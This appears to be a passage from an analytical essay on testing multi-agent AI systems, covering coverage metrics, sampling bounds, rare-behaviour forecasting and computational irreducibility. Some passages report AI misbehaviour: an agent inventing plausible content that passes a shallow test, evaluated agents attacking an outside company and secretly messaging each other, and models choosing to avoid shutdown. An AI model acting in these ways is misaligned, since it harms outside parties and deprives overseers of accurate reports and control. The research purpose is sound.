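Each item in this scheme is one agent or one edge, so a test set could reach full coverage without ever running three handovers in the order that causes a failure. The metric also does not measure whether an agent's answer is right. In a further test, Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return malformed data, and an agent sometimes replied with plausible invented content. The agent still passed, because the test checked only that it had called the tool, had not crashed and had given a substantial reply without revealing the raw error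 message.

### When a language model writes the list

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to draw up much of the list against which coverage is measured. FLARE gives the model an application's source code, and the model extracts a specification of how the agents should behave and a list of behaviours to look for. Intra-agent coverage is the share of each agent's listed behaviours that occur in testing. Inter-agent coverage is the share of valid orders of action among the agents that occur. FLARE then generates tests by varying the task, the model behind an agent, the randomness of its output or the initial order of the agents, and it favours variations that have raised coverage. A language model also matches the logs to the listed items, so it affects both the numerator and the denominator of the coverage figures.

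FLARE reached an average inter-agent coverage of 96.9% across 16 open-source applications, with full coverage in fifteen and 50% in one. The lists of valid agent orders used to measure coverage were often very short. One application makes videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. If these agents must act in a fixed order, the list has one entry, and a single successful run gives 100%. If the voice actor and the graphic designer can act in either order, the list has two entries. For ten banks whose agents can each make one payment in any order, the list would have 3,628,800 entries, and no tester could get close to full coverage by running them.

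FLARE's intra-agent coverage was 91.4% in the results table and 91.1% in the abstract. The list of behaviours to cover includes some abnormal ones, such as an agent producing nothing for three turns or continuing to talk after the task is finished, so an application that never misbehaved in these ways could not score 100%. With the abnormal behaviours excluded, FLARE scored 100% in every application.

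The number of failures also differs within the paper. The abstract reports 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems, but the introduction reports 61 such failures and 5 crashes. The tables list 56 functional failures and 5 crashes, 61 in all, so the introduction's figures seem to include the crashes twice.

Of these 56 failures, 41 were failures of individual agents, with 25 concerning an agent's own task and 16 its use of tools. In one case, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome used data from Milan. The remaining 15 concerned the order in which agents spoke or the way the group finished its work, which FLARE classes as behaviour between agents. In the video application, for example, the director's instructions let it end the work only by speaking twice in a row, but the communication settings did not allow any agent to do so. Together these rules left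 the group stuck in a loop, though neither would have caused trouble alone.

An existing tool, LLM-Fuzzer, reached 90.1% intra-agent coverage, almost the same as FLARE, but found six crashes and no other failures. This comparison does not support crediting FLARE's discoveries to its high coverage. LLM-Fuzzer could recognise only crashes, whereas FLARE uses two language-model agents to compare the logs with the specification. If LLM-Fuzzer ran a test in which an agent confused Rome with Milan, the behaviour would count towards coverage, but LLM-Fuzzer would not detect the mistake.

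Hui and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.1, the model behind FLARE, with Gemini 3 Pro. Inter-agent coverage fell to 90.6% and intra-agent coverage to 81.6%, yet the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. They attribute the extra failures to Gemini's better reasoning. But Gemini also wrote its own list of behaviours and matched the logs to it, so the lower scores could mean that FLARE tested less, that Gemini listed more behaviours, or that it matched them more strictly. Human reviewers judged 61 of the 64 parts of GPT-4.1's specifications to be correct, but that check covered only the rules for correct behaviour and left out the list of behaviours used as the denominator for coverage.

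### Systems that nobody designed as a whole

Both tools need the source code of a system that somebody designed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested workflows built with OpenAI's software kit for agents, most of which were demonstrations or research projects. FLARE's 16 applications all used Microsoft's AutoGen framework and had between 80 and 550 lines of code. The developer of such a system has already decided which tools are permitted and which orders of action are valid, so a test can check whether those tools are used and those orders occur.

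The ten competing banks have no such shared design. Each bank has the code for its own agent, and nobody has declared which agents may react to which. The operator of the payment system could list the messages that its rules allow, but agents can also affect one another without sending messages, as when a late payment leaves another bank short of money. In an open environment with no central authority, agents can come and go during the test, so even a list of the agents would soon be out of date. The score of 96.9% for a designed workflow therefore does not indicate what score a tester could achieve for independent agents in a market.

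### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined whether t-way coverage predicts how many faults a test set will detect. They used eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, and made four parameter models of each, containing 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its factors. They generated sets of 2 to 50 tests, some at random and some with tests chosen to differ from one another. They report 295,624 test sets, but their counts for the eight programs add up to 270,424. Five programs contained artificial faults (small changes to the code), and three contained real faults from bug reports.

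The researchers measured how well coverage predicted detection with R², the share of the variation in detection that a straight-line relationship with coverage accounts for. R² ranges from zero, where the relationship is no help in prediction, to one, where prediction is perfect. Three-way coverage predicted detection best overall, with an average R² of 0.59. One-way and two-way coverage tend to reach 100% quickly and then cannot distinguish between test sets. At higher strengths, there are so many combinations that small sets all cover a tiny share.

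An average R² of 0.59 is respectable, but the values ranged from about 0.01 for one parameter model of the file-compression program gzip to 0.95 for one of the text-search program grep. R² was zero for another program, but only because that parameter model allowed just six test sets. A tester who calculates three-way coverage for a new system cannot know in advance whether R² will be high or low for that system.

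The number of tests also complicates the result. Qin and colleagues analysed sets of 2 tests together with sets of 50, without describing any adjustment for size. Larger sets usually have higher coverage and find more faults, so the two will be correlated even if coverage itself does not help to find faults. For the ten banks, a set of two random scenarios covers about 12% of the pairs of states on average and has a 4% chance of including a failure, while a set of fifty covers about 96% and has a 63% chance. Coverage and detection rise together, even though covering every pair does not ensure that six agents withhold at once.

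Another of Qin and colleagues' measures suggests that test set size explains much of their result. It divides the number of different combinations in a test set by the number there would be if no test repeated any combination. Repetition accumulates as a random set grows, so this measure tends to fall as three-way coverage rises. Yet its average R² for the random sets was 0.55, close to the 0.59 for three-way coverage, and both measures averaged 0.59 for the sets with varied tests. R² does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative, so two measures that move in opposite directions as tests are added could both have a high R² just because they reflect the number of tests.

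In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, correlates with how many artificial faults a test set detects. The correlation was only low to moderate once they controlled for the number of tests, according to *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021). *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) replicated the study with tests written by language models and found a weak correlation at every test-set size it examined. Coverage was somewhat more useful for comparing one language model's tests with another's.

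Other studies are more favourable to coverage. Namin and Andrews found that test suite size and coverage both matter, according to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016). *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied the development history of two large systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other. Overall, the evidence supports using coverage as one indicator among several, but gives no reason to treat a particular score as a pass mark.

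A low score is in some ways more useful than a high one. If no scenario contains a given combination, the tester knows that the test provides no direct evidence about it. If a scenario does contain the combination, the test may still miss a failure, either because the agents happened to behave well on that run or because nobody checked the right result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites a study by Zhang and Mesbah that found a strong correlation between a test set's effectiveness and its number of assertions, the statements that check whether a result is correct. FLARE's advantage over LLM-Fuzzer likewise came from checking more kinds of result.

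Researchers have also disputed whether coverage is a useful guide for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test activates. The 2020 paper set out to measure how such metrics relate to effectiveness, because neural networks differ so much from ordinary programs that results for code may not carry over. Neuron coverage also describes only one network at a time, which is a further problem when testing groups of agents. In both sets of four bank scenarios, each agent goes through the same four states, so every agent could have the same neuron coverage in both sets, although only one set brings payments down.

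### Drawing the list from recorded events

Developers of automated vehicles also cannot test every traffic situation. De Gelder and colleagues have proposed coverage metrics for databases of driving scenarios. One approach compares the database with the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate, which might include types of road and weather. Another checks whether the scenarios account for everything relevant in recordings of driving.

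Recordings can reveal scenarios that nobody had thought to put on an engineer's list. If a stretch of driving fits none of the listed scenarios, the list is incomplete. A payment operator could similarly search its logs for days when payments slowed and no listed scenario explains why. But recordings contain only what has already happened, so the tester has to estimate separately the total probability of the kinds of event that have not yet appeared, known as the missing mass.

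### Factors missing from the parameter model

A coverage score calculated from a parameter model cannot show that the model lacks a factor. Suppose a tester has run all the joint states of the ten banks while the agents could not message one another, and then adds a messaging factor with the values "off" and "on". The number of cases doubles, so the coverage of the same tests falls from 100% to 50%.

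Recalculating two-way coverage would make the gap look much smaller. The new factor adds 80 pairs to the original 720, and the tests contain 40 of the new ones. Coverage would therefore fall only from 100% to 95%, even though the tests provide no evidence about cases in which the agents exchange messages.

Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage can mislead if a tester leaves out important features or includes unimportant ones. They describe how to find out which features matter by training a model on data that lacks one combination of features, then comparing its performance on test cases with and without that combination. In satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of the day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how often its detections were right. The season affected only how many it found, and the camera's angle affected neither. Testers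 can use this method to drop an unimportant feature or confirm an important one, but only if somebody recorded that feature.

Qin and colleagues' R² values measure how well coverage predicts the detection of faults that the tester's parameter model can reveal. Three of the four models for each program left out some factors, which the tests kept at their default values. The researchers excluded from each analysis any fault that the reduced model could not reveal, so the R² values do not reflect how many faults a tester would miss by leaving factors out.

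In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents under evaluation attacked an outside company. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. Tests that fully covered a parameter model would still have left out this case if the model had no factor for communication between agents.

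## What can a random sample say about scenarios never tried?

A coverage score is the share of possible scenarios that have been tested, so a tester has to run more scenarios to maintain it as the system grows. But if a tester draws scenarios at random and counts the failures, the accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends on how many scenarios they ran and hardly at all on how many they left out. This is the strongest reply to the argument that there are too many possible scenarios to test.

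### Why the size of the space drops out

Suppose a fraction p of all scenarios ends in failure, and a tester independently draws N scenarios at random. The share of failures in the sample estimates p, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p, is √(p(1 − p)/N). The number of possible scenarios does not appear in this formula.

In the ten-agent example, payments fail in 1.97% of the joint states. With 10,000 random joint states, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would have a failure rate between 1.7% and 2.25%. If the agents also remembered their last five states, there would be about 10³⁰ joint states. If the same fraction of them failed, a sample of 10,000 would be just as accurate, because each draw would still have a 1.97% chance of failing. In the original, smaller space, never drawing the same joint state twice would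 reduce the standard error by only about 0.5% of its value.

The rarity of the failure matters much more. An error of 0.14 percentage points is small beside a failure rate of 2% but far too large for measuring a rate of one in a million. To estimate a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a tester has to see about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. That takes about 4,800 runs for the ten banks, but 96 million runs if one scenario in a million fails. Sampling therefore answers the sceptic's objection that there are too many scenarios to test, but the objection that failures may be too rare to measure is harder to answer.

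### The rule of three

Many tests end without a failure. The estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, but failure may still be possible. The tester can instead calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with seeing no failures.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, all N runs would pass less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/N as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after N runs without a failure, which they call the rule of three.

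Ten thousand clean runs thus give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. For a system that handles a million interactions a day, that allows anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs, or about 35 days at one run per second. Lowering it to one failure a year would take about 35 years at the same rate.

The rule also treats all failures alike. Three hundred late payments a day might be tolerable, but one day when six agents withhold and payments stop might not be.

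### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA made this kind of calculation for systems such as aircraft controls. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

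Developers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which predict how reliable the latest version will be from the trend as bugs are fixed. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. Even if that continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

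Butler and Finelli did find that testers could check a system in a reasonable time if it rarely receives an input but runs quickly in a test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. This was little help with aircraft controls, which process many inputs a second, but it is encouraging for simulations of slower systems. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the ten banks' payments will fail on no more than one business day in 25,000, or about once a century. The rule of three requires 75,000 clean simulated days, which would take 21 hours at one simulated day per second. Each simulated day would take far longer with agents that run on language models. The tester also has to judge every outcome, which Butler and Finelli note can take longer than the run itself.

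Engineers also try to reach very low failure rates by having several separately written programs vote. If the programs fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their individual failure rates, which can be tiny. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates. The same objection applies to anyone who tests the ten banks' agents one by one and multiplies the results. A tester would have to watch the whole group for about 30,000 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a shared shock that makes all ten withhold on one day in 10,000.

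Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much a period of safe operation should change an assessor's existing beliefs, as Strigini (2025) later summarised it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. In their aviation example, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the assessor's initial confidence.

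Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in a billion hours, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden defect makes it fail once in 100,000 hours. A thousand hours without failure are very likely in either case, so seeing them lowers the probability of the defect only from 10% to 9.9%. A million hours without failure would lower it to about five in a million.

If the assessor instead starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from zero to one as equally likely, a long series of clean runs, whatever its length, gives only about a 50% chance that the next equally long series will also be clean. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof about part of the system or knowledge of how the developer built it. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the other evidence offered for claims of one failure in a billion hours was too weak to support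 them.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way. Testers can still establish moderate reliability. For example, 3,000 clean runs are enough to show that fewer than one run in a thousand fails.

### The mileage of driverless cars

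Driverless cars are a real case in which the evidence has since grown from far too little to a useful amount. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. By 2016, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

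Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to its safety page. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. It does not yet compare deaths alone because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is the minimum for a record with no deaths, measured against a national benchmark that includes roads where Waymo does not drive.

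The precision of the comparison with human drivers depends on Waymo's own mileage, not on the amount of driving in the country. Waymo shows that once the human benchmark exceeds about 100 million miles, enlarging it hardly changes the uncertainty in the comparison. The company never had to drive a fixed share of all possible journeys, so the sceptic's argument from size would have been wrong here.

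Derek Jones had called the 400-year figure silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini answered that this was a different problem. Kalra and Paddock had asked how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing mass use, but Jones's fleet could exist only after mass use was allowed. Large-scale use eventually supplies the data, but the public bears the risk in the meantime.

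### How to estimate what has not appeared

The rule of three works for any failure the tester can recognise. A tester may also want to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of situation that have not yet turned up. I. J. Good published a way to do this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

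Suppose the operator of the ten banks' payment system sorts 1,000 past days into kinds, such as "one bank offline, normal volume" or "rumour, high volume". The log contains 31 kinds, of which 14 occur at least three times, 5 occur twice and 12 occur once. The estimated missing mass is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. At 250 business days a year, the operator should expect about three days a year of a kind not in the log.

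This works because a day removed at random from the log can be treated as a new day. Its kind will be missing from the other 999 days only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 12 days in 1,000. So 1.2% is a good estimate of how often new days will bring new kinds. The operator doesn't need to know how many kinds exist. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.1%.

The estimate is rough when few kinds occur once. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 random joint states of the ten banks and sorts them by how many agents withhold. A typical sample includes every number from zero to seven several times, and eight either once or not at all. If eight occurs once, the estimate is 0.1%, but the true missing mass is about 0.003%. If eight doesn't occur, the estimate is zero, but the true missing mass is about 0.04%.

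The result also depends on how the tester groups observations into kinds. If the tester treated each distinct transcript of a free-text conversation as its own kind, nearly all would occur once and the estimate would be close to 100%. If the tester put all the transcripts into one kind, the estimate would be zero. With finer kinds, the tester can learn more about what could happen but needs more data.

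Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought the method into software testing by applying it to fuzzing, in which a tool sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs. It compares a tester to a biologist looking for new species. Each input is an observation, and a species might be a path through the program's code. If the tool has seen no failures and any failure would count as a new species, the missing mass is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a failure. This gives the tester a reason to stop when the limit is low enough.

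Many fuzzing tools generate more inputs like those that reached new code, so the chance of finding a given error rises during the test. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimates can then be far too low. FLARE, the tool for testing groups of language-model agents, also favours variations that have raised coverage, so its runs would not be a suitable sample for the simple Good-Turing estimate.

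### How much driving completes a list of scenario types?

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats the same question as a coupon collector's problem. In the usual form of that problem, a collector buys random picture cards and wants to know how many purchases it will take to complete the set. In the paper's version, the cards are types of traffic situation, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and some are much rarer than others.

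Developers don't know whether their list of types is complete, so Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability. They reduce the other probabilities in proportion and simulate repeated sampling to find how many recorded situations it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one. If the developers have recorded more situations than that and found nothing new, they stop.

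For a list of 15 fairly common types, it took 2,991 recorded situations to have a 95% chance of seeing every type when the imaginary type had a probability of one in 1,000. When its probability was one in 10,000, it took 29,966. These results follow the rule of three because the imaginary type is by far the rarest and the others turn up long before it does. For a probability of one in 100,000, Hauer and colleagues report 332,544 situations, about 11% more than the rule gives.

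A different list, with 30 types and some as rare as one in 10,000, took 46,007 recorded situations even when the imaginary type had a probability of one in 1,000. Most of those situations are needed only to see the rare known types again, which the developers don't need to do. About 3,000 situations are enough to check whether they have missed a type as common as the imaginary one.

A more important weakness is that the method considers one undiscovered type at a time. A thousand undiscovered types, each with a probability of one in 100,000, would together account for 1% of driving. Developers with 3,000 recorded situations could rightly say that they had probably not missed any type as common as one in 1,000, yet about one situation in a hundred would still be new to them. The Good-Turing estimate would show this, since about 30 of the 3,000 situations would be of those rare types, nearly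 all seen only once.

A complete list of scenario types also doesn't show how well the system handles each one. Hauer and colleagues treat that as a separate problem and recommend searching within each type for extreme cases that are likely to cause failures.

### Choosing a safe design from sampled scenarios

An operator may also use sampled scenarios to choose a rule or a set of limits, rather than to judge a system that already exists. The usual bound is then too optimistic, because the operator has picked the design that did well on the same sample. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi addressed this problem with the scenario approach, which they developed in the mid-2000s for designing control systems.

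Suppose the payment operator wants to set a minimum cash reserve for each of the ten banks, at the lowest total cost, so that every bank can make its payments. The operator draws N random scenarios and finds the cheapest set of reserves that works in all of them. A later and simpler form of Calafiore and Campi's result gives a sufficient number of scenarios:

N ≥ (2/e)(ln(1/b) + d)

Here e is the tolerated violation probability, meaning the share of new scenarios in which the chosen reserves are allowed to fail. The symbol b is the risk that the guarantee itself fails because the sample was unrepresentative, and d is the number of decision variables, which is ten because the operator sets ten reserves.

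With e at 1% and b at one in a million, the operator needs 4,764 scenarios. Reducing b to one in a billion raises this only to 6,145, because b appears inside a logarithm. Reducing e to 0.1% instead raises it tenfold, to 47,632. Again, the number needed doesn't depend on how many scenarios are possible or how many factors vary within each one.

The guarantee requires the cost to be convex, as a simple total is, and the acceptable designs in every scenario to form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable sets of reserves is also acceptable. In a convex problem with d decision variables, at most d of the sampled scenarios determine the cheapest design, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. A new scenario can make the design fail only if it would be one of the determining scenarios when added to the sample. Since the new scenario is another random draw, the chance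 of this is at most d/(N + 1) on average, or about 0.2% for the ten reserves and 4,764 scenarios. The reasoning is similar to removing one day from the log in the Good-Turing estimate.

Agents that react to the design can easily violate the convexity condition. For example, an operator might have to decide how long a payment may wait before the system releases it. Limits of one minute and one hour might both work, while a limit of thirty minutes fails because the agents all retry at that moment. Campi and other researchers later extended the approach to non-convex problems. The guarantee then depends on how many of the sampled scenarios determine the design, which the operator learns only after solving the problem.

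An operator who chooses from a short list does not need the convexity condition. If there are K candidate designs, the chance that at least one with a violation probability above e passes all N scenarios is at most K(1 − e)ᴺ. With 100 candidate rules for releasing payments, e at 1% and b at one in a million, 1,843 scenarios are enough, however the agents react.

### Predicting behaviour rarer than anything in the sample

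The rule of three uses only the fact that every run passed. A tester who also knows how close each run came to failing may be able to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried this with single language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic, which developed the models they tested.

They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a request for dangerous chemical instructions 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once. It would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the query's elicitation probability is 0.0001. A deployed model might answer millions of queries, and the greatest danger often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities.

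To predict the worst queries in a larger set, the researchers extended the trend of the ten highest values in a small sample. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 60. Testing a thousand queries could therefore reveal the risk of a query that breaks the model fairly often, even though none of the thousand does. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern but does not guarantee it.

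Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the wider range of sample sizes in their main experiment, 72% were that close, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

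Another experiment measured how likely a model was to choose misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Estimates of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

These are good results for a method that predicts events it has not seen, but they don't support a precise safety limit. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, and deployment may require a factor of a million or more. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the study did not examine what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers often do.

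The study did not include interacting agents, but a tester could adapt the idea by running each group scenario many times and recording how often it fails, or the highest number of agents that withhold at once. This would work only if the trend continued up to the failure. In the ten-bank example, a safeguard that starts when the fifth agent withholds could make it much less likely that a sixth withholds than the trend implies, while agents that react to one another's delays could make it much more likely.

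### Are test runs independent draws from real use?

All these methods assume that each run is an independent draw from the operational distribution, which is how often each situation arises in real use. Strigini agrees with a colleague that these assumptions are normally wrong, but still finds the calculations useful. A claim that would need more evidence than anyone has, even if the assumptions held, is certainly too optimistic in real conditions.

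A uniform sample of joint states contains too few of the aligned states that shared news makes likely in real use. Recordings of real use are an imperfect substitute because they show how the old system behaved. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a recorded drive in which a car moves into a gap between two others and comes too close to one of them. A new version that keeps a greater distance would never enter the gap, so the recording would no longer test a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing and that every new system needs new test cases. The problem is worse with interacting agents, because when one agent chooses differently, it changes what all the others see.

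When a model is updated, it is unclear whether earlier runs still count as evidence. Waymo pools miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, and Waymo uses a separate process to approve new releases. Pooling would be risky for a group of agents in which one update can change how the others respond. If each of the ten banks updates its agent once a month, on different dates, any one combination of versions lasts only three days on average. An operator who counted only runs of the current combination would never collect many.

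Runs can also be correlated. A tester might reach 10,000 runs by repeating each of 100 scenarios 100 times. If each scenario is repeated m times and the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario is r, N runs are equivalent to about N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs. With r at 0.1, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 917, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%. If the scenario completely determines the outcome, they are equivalent to only 100, and the bound is 3%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate r from the results, so running 10,000 different scenarios once each is safer.

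This problem is most severe in live operation, because a payment system has only one history. At a million interactions a day, 10,000 interactions take less than fifteen minutes, and they all share the same news, model versions and queue of unsettled payments. They may be 10,000 observations of whether an agent formats a payment correctly, but they are closer to a single observation of whether the group will seize up. Even if 20 years without such a failure counted as 20 independent observations, the upper bound on the chance of one would be about 14% a year. The years aren't fully independent, since banks change their behaviour after every scare.

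Simulation can supply the missing histories. A tester can start each run with a new random sequence of outside events, so that the runs are independent, and can hold the model versions fixed. But the sample then estimates the simulator's failure rate, so a bound on the real failure rate must also allow for differences between the simulator and real use. Suppose 10,000 simulated days pass without failure, but 1% of real days involve something that the simulator cannot produce, such as a message between agents that the parameter model leaves out. In the worst case, all of those days end in failure, so the upper bound on the real failure rate is about 1.03% rather than 0.03%, and running more simulated days cannot bring it below 1%.

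## Is emergent behaviour computationally irreducible, and would that defeat scenario testing?

Random sampling requires no theory of how agents interact, because the tester only runs scenarios and counts failures. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no theory could predict their behaviour faster than running them. A sceptic about scenario testing can go further and conclude that results from tested scenarios are no evidence about untested ones. Wolfram developed his claim by studying very simple systems, where it is fairly easy to separate what mathematicians have proved from what they only suspect.

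### Rows of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a row and each is black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have 2³ = 8 colourings, and a rule gives the middle cell a new colour for each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, this is Rule 110:

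| Three cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gets its number from the lower row, since 01101110 is binary for 110. Starting from a single black cell, it produces 11, then 111, then 1101.

Many cellular automata can be predicted without running every step. Rule 254 makes a cell black if any of the three cells is black, so one black cell grows into a block of 2n + 1 black cells after n steps. Rule 158 looks more complicated, but Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that its rows also follow a pattern. From a single black cell, the even-numbered rows are 11101, 111011101 and so on, and the odd-numbered rows from the third onwards are 1110011, 11100110011 and so on. Computing row 1,000 step by step takes about a million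 cell updates, but someone who knows the pattern can write down its 2,001 cells directly. Nobody has found such a pattern for Rule 110, or for Rule 30, whose rows look random.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that there is no shortcut for predicting most systems with complex behaviour. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* he added the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If that is right, an observer who tries to predict such a process faster than it runs has no more computational power than the process itself. The principle is an unproven hypothesis about the world.

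Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Some questions about Rule 110 are therefore undecidable. A starting row can encode a program so that a certain pattern appears only if the program eventually stops. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, so none can tell for every starting row whether the pattern will appear. This undecidability holds only if the row's length and the running time are unlimited.

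A universal system is not necessarily irreducible. A laptop is universal too, apart from its limited memory, yet we can know that a program that sorts names will put them in alphabetical order without running it. Zwirn and Delahaye show that a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a programmable computer, cannot be made much faster for all programs at once, but particular programs may still have shortcuts. Neary and Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that even a huge number of parallel processors could not dramatically speed up such problems, but this too is unproved.

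### A formal definition

Wolfram's original idea was that the only way to reach step n is to go through all the earlier steps. Zwirn and Delahaye found this too strict, because a program might go through slightly altered versions of every state and correct only the last one. Such a program would technically avoid the earlier states without saving any work.

Their definition allows for this. Let f(n) be the system's state after n steps. The function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must produce, in order, a piece of data for each earlier step from which another program can recover that step's state in negligible time. The recovery time is negligible if it grows more slowly than the average time per step of the fastest step-by-step simulation.

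They then prove that no program can find f(n) faster than the fastest simulation by more than a constant factor. By the definition, any program that computes f(n) leaves data for every earlier step. Adding instructions to recover each earlier state from those data takes negligible extra time and turns the program into a step-by-step simulation. This simulation cannot be faster than the fastest one, so the original program cannot be much faster either.

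The theorem still lacks an example. According to *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023), proving that any computationally irreducible function exists is an open mathematical problem. The 2011 paper lists candidates, among them Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal. The last has a shortcut. Starting from 2, one can reach 2¹⁰²⁴ by doubling 1,023 times or by squaring ten times (4, 16, 256 and so on). With a fast method of multiplication, the saving grows without limit as n increases. A process that seems to require every step can therefore still have a shortcut.

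Some writers nonetheless treat irreducibility as established. Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, states that most complex systems "have been proved to be computationally irreducible", but thinks this matters little in practice. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, base the same claim on algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. The theory does show that nearly all strings have no short description. Fewer than one in a thousand binary strings can be shortened by more than ten digits.

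But irreducibility concerns the time a program needs, not its length. The fastest program for producing a random string is long, because it contains the whole string and prints it. A program for producing a row of a cellular automaton can be short but slow, since the rule number, the starting row and the step number are enough to specify the row. A theorem about typical strings therefore does not show that typical systems lack shortcuts.

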